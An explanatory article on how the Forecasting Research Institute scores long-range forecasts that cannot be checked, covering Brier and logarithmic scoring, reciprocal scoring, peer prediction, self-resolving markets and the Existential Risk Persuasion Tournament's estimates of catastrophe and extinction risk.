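# How the Forecasting Research Institute Scores Long-Range Forecasts That Cannot Be Checked

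## Why can ordinary scoring not reward forecasts about the distant future?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a US nonprofit that studies how to make probability forecasts more accurate and more useful to decision-makers. Its research director is the economist Ezra Karger, and its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting competitions for decades. Much of FRI's work concerns threats to humanity over the rest of this century, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers normally judge forecasters by waiting to see what happens. That takes too long for questions about 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

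FRI's researchers have developed two methods intended to do for long-range forecasts what ordinary scoring does well for short-range ones. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Proxy questions resolve (their answers become known) within a few years, and those answers should shift the estimate of the distant outcome.

### How a tournament scores a forecast

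In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers later rank them by accuracy. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of geopolitical events (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, and the questions typically resolved within 12 months.

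IARPA ranked the groups by Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event the score is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

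Because the gap between p and y is squared, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. The table compares three reports she might make if she believes an event has an 80% chance. The last column shows a simpler penalty, the gap between p and y without squaring.

| Report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
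|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

She does best under the Brier score by reporting what she believes, but under the plain gap by exaggerating to 100%. If she believes q and reports p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if only reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty.

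The same formula shows a weakness with rare events. Someone who believes 1% but writes 0.1% expects to lose only 0.000081 points, although the two probabilities differ tenfold. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer a logarithmic rule for catastrophes. It scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it occurs.

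Tetlock and Barbara Mellers were part of the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament in all four years. The project recruited volunteers from around the world, trained them, and each year put the most accurate 2%, known as superforecasters, in elite teams. Their reputation rests on their scores on short-range questions, since most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

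### Questions nobody can score in time

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews ways of paying for information that the buyer cannot check. Ordinary scoring fails in three of the cases it describes, each in a different way: outcomes in the distant future, the effects of policies, and catastrophes that would make the payment worthless.

The first problem is the delay before payment. At a 5% discount rate, a prize of $100 payable in 75 years is worth 100/1.05⁷⁵, or about $2.60, today. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy, because discounting shrinks every possible payment by the same factor and doesn't change their order. But the forecaster has little reason to do any work. If a week of careful research would raise her expected prize by $20, that week is now worth about 50 cents to her. A sponsor could invest $100 at 5% and promise her the proceeds,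 roughly $3,900, but she will probably die before they are paid.

Delay also removes feedback, so forecasters can't learn from their errors. In Tetlock's early tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts who reason from one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own fields. Karger and colleagues report his explanation in the 2022 plan. He suggests that people feel freer to follow their theories and pay less attention to data when they don't expect to be scored soon. The plan treats this as a hypothesis to test.

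Scoring rules that normally reward honesty can fail to do so when the question is whether humanity will go extinct. Suppose an organiser pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, and can pay only if humanity survives. A forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance gets $99 if she says so and humanity survives, but $100 if she reports zero. If humanity goes extinct, she gets nothing whatever she said, so zero is the better report. If she believes the risk is 50%, honesty pays $75 in the surviving world and zero still pays $100. The logarithmic rule has the same defect, because its infinite penalty for wrongly reporting zero applies only if humanity goes extinct, when nobody can collect it. Lehmann gives a more everyday example, in which a manager asks for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays at the end of that quarter. An employee who cares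 only about the money should answer zero, however shaky the firm is.

To estimate a policy's effect, a tournament could ask how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many will die if it doesn't. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains that the difference between the two forecasts is not the effect of the mandate, because mandates may reduce deaths but more deaths also make a mandate more likely.

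An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A forecaster thinks a severe outbreak and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mask mandate, she expects 1,000,000 deaths in the severe outbreak and 200,000 in the mild one. She is sure that a mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case. She also expects the government to impose one with 80% probability in the severe outbreak and 20% in the mild one. Her honest forecast is then 672,000 deaths given a mandate and 360,000 given no mandate. Subtracting the second from the first would suggest that the mandate causes 312,000 deaths. Both forecasts follow correctly from her beliefs, but the first is higher because a mandate would be strong evidence that the outbreak is severe.

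In the 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues propose asking instead for a baseline forecast and one that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The forecaster then doesn't have to consider what sort of world would pass a mandate. But the government will not adopt the policy immediately, so the second question never resolves. Even if the government did, nobody could observe how many deaths would have occurred without the policy. Organisers can therefore score the conditional forecast whose condition comes true, which doesn't isolate the policy's effect, or ask about the effect directly and have no outcome to score the forecast against.

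### Why old forecasts are little help

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed long-range forecasts that people made decades ago and concluded that we can learn very little from them. He did the review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. If some kinds of forecaster had turned out to be reliable, we might have avoided these scoring problems by trusting similar people now.

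Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 study predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Other forecasts are precise, but the statistics needed to check them are missing or inconsistent. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident error from a cautious one. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline for comparison, and without one, forecasters can look accurate just by predicting easy things. Organisers often had no plan to check the answers, so it is unclear how hard the forecasters tried.

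Tetlock's own studies avoid most of these faults. For the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts precise questions with horizons of one to 25 years. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so its "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues published further results from the longer forecasts in 2023. Muehlhauser finds one encouraging sign in the Good Judgment Project's data. On a rough measure of how well forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, superforecasters did about as well 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days. That is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but a year is a short base for extrapolating to 2100.

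*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but it still lists extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions as an open problem.

### Scoring people against other people

If the truth is unavailable, an organiser can compare a person's report with other people's reports, which are available now. Economists call this peer prediction. These methods are usually traced to a thought experiment that John Maynard Keynes published in 1936, in which a newspaper prints a hundred photographs and asks readers to choose the prettiest faces. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice, so the newspaper can award it without settling who is prettiest. But this gives readers no reason to consult their own taste, and they try to guess what the others will guess instead.

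Later designs also compare people's answers with each other, but try to keep those answers honest. Output agreement rewards two people when their answers match, as in a 2004 computer game in which both players label the same picture. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed the same year, asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. It favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

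Output agreement handles private knowledge poorly. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise the species. Bayesian truth serum handles this better in theory, but it needs strong assumptions about people's prior beliefs, and few participants can understand how it rewards them.

All such methods give weaker guarantees than a proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, honesty gives a forecaster the best expected score whatever anyone else does. Under peer prediction, honesty is at best an equilibrium, in which it gives each forecaster the best expected score provided the others are honest too. Other equilibria may give higher scores. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon learned to coordinate on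 false reports that earned them more, and were less truthful than a control group on a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth in it took no effort, so the flat fee had an advantage it would not have in serious forecasting. Even so, Lehmann sensibly advises scoring forecasts against the truth where it will be available.

### From Tetlock's tournaments to FRI

FRI's program began before FRI existed. Karger, Joshua Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock dated their paper on reciprocal scoring 31 October 2021. Karger was at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Monrad at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the other two at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. None listed FRI as an affiliation. IARPA and Open Philanthropy funded them, and Open Philanthropy also funded planning work by Tetlock in October 2021.

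In the research plan that followed on 18 March 2022, Karger and colleagues describe the IARPA competitions as "first-generation" tournaments, which were rigorous about accuracy but often confined to questions of doubtful relevance. They want the next generation to keep objective scores as the "gold standard" for short-range questions and to add "silver-standard" intersubjective scores, which measure how well people predict each other's judgments. They acknowledge that two groups can agree because they share a misconception, so they propose to trust silver-standard scores only where the scores show some statistical value, for instance by predicting outcomes that researchers can check.

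Later that year the group ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced its launch on 13 December 2022, describing itself as a new organization and the tournament as recently completed. Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, also says FRI was formed in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *Forecasting Research Institute*, lists two grants to it totalling $6,305,675 over three years. The projects in the launch announcement included research on how to judge and reward answers to "unresolvable and far-future questions", with reciprocal scoring as the example.

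## How does reciprocal scoring reward a forecast whose answer is unknown?

In the version of reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two teams that have no contact, and asks both teams the same question. Each person's prize is larger the closer their forecast is to the other team's median, measured by squared distance.

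Suppose the question is the chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the five members of Team B say 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 40%. Their median is 4%. A member of Team A who said 5% is one point from that median, for a squared error of 1. Another who said 10% is six points away, for a squared error of 36. The organiser can pay them both the same day. The method uses the median because a single extreme forecast can distort the average, as the 40% does here by raising Team B's average to 11%.

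The score does not depend on the true risk, so the method works only if Team A's members think that careful, honest forecasting is the best way to predict Team B's forecast.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a large prize only if all three match.

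This game has three simple equilibria, in which all three players write 0, all write 100 million, or all write 500 million. In each, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob expects the others to write 0, doing the modelling and submitting the result would take work and lose him the prize. The organiser can't tell a good equilibrium from a bad one, since she doesn't know the answer.

The paper rules out the two lazy equilibria by adding further assumptions. Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that some player always does this work, though they needn't know who. The prize is large enough to justify the effort, and everyone believes that anyone who does the serious work will reach the same number. A player who writes 0 or 100 million then can't win, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one where everyone writes 500 million.

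This result depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the rule the paper recommends for real tournaments, one forecaster like Anna is not enough. If the other eleven members of her team write 100 million, the team's median is still 100 million, and everyone on the opposite team does best by writing 100 million too. About half of each team has to do the serious work before the median moves.

### What the formal model assumes

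The paper's formal model drops the guaranteed hard worker and assumes that everyone cares at least a little about being right. A forecaster's utility is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the true quantity, f is her forecast and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The weight α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for matching others, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Her effort buys a private estimate of θ that is right on average and has variance 1/e. Her best forecast is then

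f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

(The paper omits the division by α + π, which is needed to make the weights add up to one.) Her private estimate is all she knows about θ, so it is her best guess at the truth. If she expects the others to report their own estimates honestly, it is also her best guess at their average. Both guesses are the same number, so she reports it.

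The forecaster's expected loss from inaccuracy is (α + π)/e, so a bigger prize also gives her more reason to work harder. If her cost rises in proportion to effort, quadrupling α + π doubles the effort she chooses.

The model predicts honest forecasts only if α, the weight forecasters give to the truth, is above zero. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to add 50 million to their honest estimate. If α is zero, the best reply is to add 50 million too, so the exaggeration persists. If π is four times α, the best reply is to add 40 million. But if everyone expects 40 million, the best reply is 32 million, and so on down to zero. In theory, even a slight concern for the truth is enough to remove the exaggeration, although real forecasters may not follow the reasoning that far.

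Forecasters who care about the truth can still share a mistake without knowing it. If they all relied on the same flawed model of how diseases spread, every private estimate might be 50 million too high. They would report their estimates honestly, the two medians would agree, and the organiser would pay out in full. The formal model excludes this case by assuming that private estimates are right on average. The 2021 paper discusses a variant by Scoblic and colleagues in which forecasters predict the views of several schools of thought that are known to disagree, in their case about China. This makes it harder to overlook a rival view, but it can't expose an error that every school makes.

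### When everyone has read the same things

The model also assumes that forecasters share no information about θ before they start, but real forecasters read many of the same papers and news stories. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed the effects of such shared information in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002).

Suppose a well-known public estimate puts pandemic deaths at 100 million, Anna's own research says 500 million, and the two are equally reliable. If she cares only about the truth, she gives each a weight of 50% and reports 300 million. Now suppose that matching the others carries 80% of the weight in her reward. Her best guess is that their private research averages 300 million, but they have seen the public figure too, so she expects their honest beliefs to average only 200 million. That pulls her report down. The others reason in the same way and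 lean further towards the public figure, which pulls her down again. If r is the share of the reward that depends on matching others, the weight she puts on her own research settles at

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

When r is 0.8, this is about 17%, so she reports 167 million. When r is 1, it is zero, and nobody's private research affects the forecasts.

Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this. Their private errors cancel out in a large crowd, but the average still contains five-sixths of the public figure's error, compared with half if everyone cared only about the truth. If the organiser offers a bigger prize, forecasters do more research, but r also rises, so they report less of what they find.

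### How the designers answer objections

Karger and colleagues accept that the method is "not knave-proof". They worry, for example, that a forecaster who has read a useful article in a language few people know will ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Their remedy is large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That chance rises to 28% for a team of twelve, and to about 60% for 50 people with a 1% chance each. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to shift the team's median.

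A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to copy that optimism. To address this, the paper proposes recruiting people with strong records, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. That argument should reassure someone forecasting next year's oil price, but it is weaker for questions about 2100, where nobody has a record.

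To discourage laziness, the designers suggest requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions and holding a separate contest in which outside judges rate written explanations. Collusion is another risk. Two friends on opposite teams can do little to shift a median, but one can tell the other what her team is thinking. To limit this, organisers can hide who is on which team, monitor how people reason, and score forecasts against several teams or randomly chosen individuals.

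### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested whether this kind of reward produces accurate forecasts. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed the answers of 1,284 of them. The ten questions all resolved on 30 June, less than four weeks later, and covered quantities such as COVID-19 deaths in India, the oil price and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, from the 5th (a value they thought had a 5% chance of being too high) to the 95th.

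The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, $100 bonuses went to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. (The paper calls this Brier scoring, although the answers were quantities.) In the reciprocal group, the bonuses went to the five people who came closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same bonuses, regardless of accuracy.

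| Group | People | Median error, 50% forecasts only | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 min |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 min |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 min |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 min |

Lower numbers are better. Zero is the control group's average error, and one unit is the standard deviation of that group's errors. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the groups perform equally). On the second measure, it did worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03). It beat the control group on both measures.

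The second result is hard to interpret because that measure penalises forecasters for expressing uncertainty. It takes the squared distance between every percentile and the true value, so someone who gives the same number for all five percentiles can beat someone who gives an honest range. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two, which may partly explain its worse score.

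The p-value of 0.40 on the main measure doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. The average error (the table gives medians) was 0.06 units higher under reciprocal scoring than under Brier scoring, with a rough 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.19 higher. Brier scoring beat the control group by 0.18 on the same scale, so the averages alone can't rule out that reciprocal scoring loses that entire advantage. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then show that the actual loss was smaller.

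Some of the gap between the reciprocal and control groups may also come from their instructions rather than from the scoring. The reciprocal group was told that superforecasters are very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be "as accurate as possible". The control group was told to answer as they would when talking with friends.

Lehmann adds that the experiment had ordinary participants predict the forecasts of an expert panel, instead of having two teams predict each other. The researchers scored the experts on real outcomes. This is closer to proxy scoring, which treats a combined forecast as a stand-in for the truth, and participants had good reason to trust the panel's forecasts more than their own guesses. Two equally skilled teams might behave differently, and skilled forecasters might be better at colluding. Lehmann also reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025)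 found proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

### Two teams forecast the pandemic

The second study in the 2021 paper used two teams, each of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast US deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden policy change and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance from the other team's median.

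The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 would be an identical order). They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent almost none that year.

Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. The paper describes that outcome as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but its appendix puts the 75th percentile at 333,000 and the 95th at 450,000. The 2021 forecasts were even further off. The median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 deaths by 29 September. Paying these skilled forecasters to predict each other did not prevent a large error.

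The ranking may still be better than the totals, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence of that, since both drew on published models and news. Later research gives the ranking mixed support. A study of European regions by Sharma and colleagues found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, as the forecasters predicted. But several other studies found weak effects from stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated the best single policy, although the tournament's version was stricter than most American orders.

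Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason (given by seven people) was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate. The forecasting platform displayed their own team's median, so it served as the kind of public signal that Morris and Shin describe. Four people said they had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

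### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to protect private information by scoring people against someone who knows more than they do. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and report a probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast then takes the place of the true answer. If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the final one is F, a forecaster receives

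F log(q/p) + (1 − F) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster moves the market's forecast from 20% to 40%. If the final forecast is 60%, she earns 0.30 units because she moved the market toward it. If the final forecast is 20%, she loses 0.09 units. If everyone repeats the opening number, no one earns anything, whereas under reciprocal scoring two teams that put in no effort could collect the full prize.

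A forecaster might still try to mislead the final forecaster, who will treat her report as evidence. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so exaggerating can be profitable if few people forecast after her. The designers therefore pay the last k forecasters a flat fee and score only the earlier ones, who each have at least k people after them. If enough new information arrives later, one false report makes little difference to the final forecast, and honest reporting becomes an equilibrium.

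The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much each person knows. Suppose every forecaster has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that a forecaster expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

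Those clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. Clues from people who have all read the same mistaken report don't meet that condition, so this design doesn't solve shared error either. The proof also assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, is neutral about financial risk and starts from the same prior beliefs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design the clearest candidate for one of its own problems, but raises concerns about these assumptions and about the power of the final trader. It also notes that the design requires traders not to care what the forecast turns out to be, which is doubtful when the forecast could influence policy.

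Lehmann thinks "market" is the wrong name for sequential peer prediction. More broadly, he criticizes researchers for producing many elaborate mechanisms but few convincing experiments, so he doesn't yet recommend using any of the mechanisms in science, policy or business.

Experiments do exist for a simpler design, a market that stops at a random moment and pays traders the closing price. *Self-resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) found it practically as accurate as an ordinary market when traders used play money to estimate the share of black balls in an urn. Lehmann notes that very few of the traders passed the comprehension check, so they may not have understood that the two markets paid out differently. He also objects that the price in this design is a bubble with no underlying value.

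Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their version, but nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. *Evidence Markets* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that markets show what traders believe but not why, by letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts. *Follow the money, not the majority*, by Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), is the closest recent experimental work. Participants endorse or reject a statement and trade an asset whose value depends on how many people endorse the statement. The organiser then trusts whichever side made money, which gave better answers than siding with the majority. But according to Lehmann, who cites an earlier version of the paper, the market didn't make people's reports any more truthful than asking them directly.

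## Does skill at predicting other forecasters show whose existential-risk estimates to trust?

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring mainly as a way to motivate forecasters. An organiser can also use the scores to decide whose forecasts deserve more weight, but this second use needs different evidence, because a bonus might make everybody work harder without showing who is best. Researchers have to show that people who are good at predicting other forecasters also make more accurate forecasts.

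In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting each other's forecasts, a skill FRI calls intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of existential risk. If this measure identifies good forecasters, their lower estimates are a reason to worry less about existential risk.

### How well peer scores pick out accurate forecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared ways of finding good forecasters, using data on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well the person's record on one half predicted their accuracy on the other. They also tried test results and qualifications as predictors. One measure, the proxy score, was the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast. An organiser can calculate this score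 before any question resolves.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy (sign ignored) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question only | 0.52 |
| Average size of changes to a forecast | 0.45 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that proxy scores account for about 36% of the variation in accuracy between people, compared with 55% for past accuracy. That is impressive for a measure that uses no outcomes. The review also covers a smaller study of 175 forecasters and 11 questions, in which the correlation on new questions was 0.44 and proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones.

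Proxy scores work because a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. If the crowd's forecast is the right probability, the people closest to it also have the best expected Brier scores. If the crowd is wrong, the ranking can reverse. For example, if the crowd says 10% and the right probability is 40%, someone who says 10% gets a perfect proxy score and someone who says 40% gets a bad one.

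Atanasov and Himmelstein didn't test reciprocal scores, because the project's full dataset doesn't include people's predictions of each other's forecasts. The difference between reciprocal and proxy scores matters here because a person with unusual opinions will have a poor proxy score but may still know exactly what everyone else thinks.

FRI researchers have also developed a one-hour test of forecasting skill, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which Mark Himmelstein and colleagues first released in 2024. It combines reasoning tasks, such as updating a probability on new evidence, with real forecasting questions. The test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on many kinds of events, and two-thirds of superforecasters scored above its 75th percentile. But the variance figure is for the whole test, so we can't infer from it how much intersubjective scores would contribute alone.

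One way of analysing the test data has the same weakness as proxy scoring. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers of 1,194 participants. The model estimates a typical shared error for each question and gives high ability scores to people whose forecasts are close to the one it predicts. If everyone is too low by the same amount, the model attributes the error to the question and nobody's ability score falls. This approach is reasonable for ranking people on ordinary questions, but it can't reveal that a whole group is wrong.

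### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. (Published accounts disagree on which group had 80 members and which had 89.) In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams drawn from their own group. Next, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Finally, each merged team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again. FRI paid prizes for persuasive written explanations as well as for forecasts.

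For questions about years after 2030, FRI used a modified version of the 2021 reciprocal scoring method. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions, so they could state unpopular views without hurting their scores, but the scoring also gave them no direct reason to take care over their own estimates.

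FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100, together with the medians for extinction caused by AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

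A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The AI extinction question also counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. (In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the AI figures, but these are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

Avital Morris, writing with FRI, says the participants disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much after discussing it as before.

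People with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates for every source of catastrophe and extinction risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts also gave lower estimates than AI experts as a whole.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, adds that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Their own forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when they face less risk of an embarrassing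 score.

### Why people in the minority score badly

A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose 100 people estimate the risk of some catastrophe. Eighty say 1% and twenty say 10%, so the median is 1%. When asked to predict the median, each person guesses a number halfway between the actual median and their own estimate.

The eighty predict 1% and make no error. The twenty predict 5.5%, which is 4.5 points too high, for a squared error of about 20. This calculation doesn't use the real risk. If the real risk is 10%, the twenty have the best estimates and the worst intersubjective scores. If eighty people had believed 10% and twenty had believed 1%, the less worried group would have scored badly instead.

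The choice of scale can make this worse for people with high estimates. Suppose the median estimate is 1%, and two people, one who believes 0.1% and one who believes 10%, assume that everyone agrees with them. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but in squared percentage points their errors are 0.81 and 81. A logarithmic score would treat them equally.

AI-risk proponents' overestimates of other people's forecasts do not by themselves show that they reason badly. It would help to know whether equally extreme sceptics underestimated those forecasts by a similar factor. Scoring people on one topic and looking at their risk estimates for another would not remove the problem, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, and could be in the minority on all three.

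Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community, and many have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may know what their colleagues think without knowing more about extinction. Since they also gave lower risk estimates, this familiarity alone would produce some of the link between high scores and low estimates.

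### The case for using the scores anyway

A forecast of what other people will say can be checked. The AI-risk proponents spent months in discussion with people who disagreed with them and still overestimated how worried others were. That is at least some evidence about how they handle information that conflicts with their views, even if people often overestimate how much others share their opinions.

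Karger and colleagues gave another reason in their 2022 plan, where they predicted that forecasts of other people's views would lose accuracy more slowly over long horizons than forecasts of events. They reasoned that forecasters get feedback on their predictions of others' views almost at once, and so have more reason to be careful with them. To test this, they proposed pairing every long-range question with one about other people's answers and checking how the two kinds of forecast perform as time passes.

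The scores could also help identify careless participants, and the XPT seems to have had some. In online comments, participants described teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster reportedly estimated that fewer than 100 more humans will ever be born. A participant whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster said he had no record as one and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion.

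Others blamed the format. One participant commented on FRI's announcement that he had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. The dropout rate was 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

Carelessness matters more when probabilities are tiny. When FRI surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected tournament participants less, since most experts had already considered the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Still, someone who types 5% without much thought has given a very high estimate of extinction risk, and has probably not thought hard about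 other people's answers either. If many participants did this, the link between poor intersubjective scores and high risk estimates would partly reflect carelessness, and it would make sense to give those participants less weight.

That argument supports ignoring the worst scorers. It is a much weaker reason to prefer the top fifth to the fifth below, because nearly everyone in both groups may have been careful, and projection could account for more of the difference between them. Atanasov and Himmelstein's evidence also supports this distinction, since proxy scores were slightly better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones.

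In the interview, Karger responds to the complaint that participants didn't engage properly by citing a follow-up study, in which 22 people with very different views on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He says they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their views had barely converged. This is good evidence that more discussion would not have produced agreement in the XPT. It doesn't rule out careless forecasts in the XPT, because the follow-up used a small, selected group.

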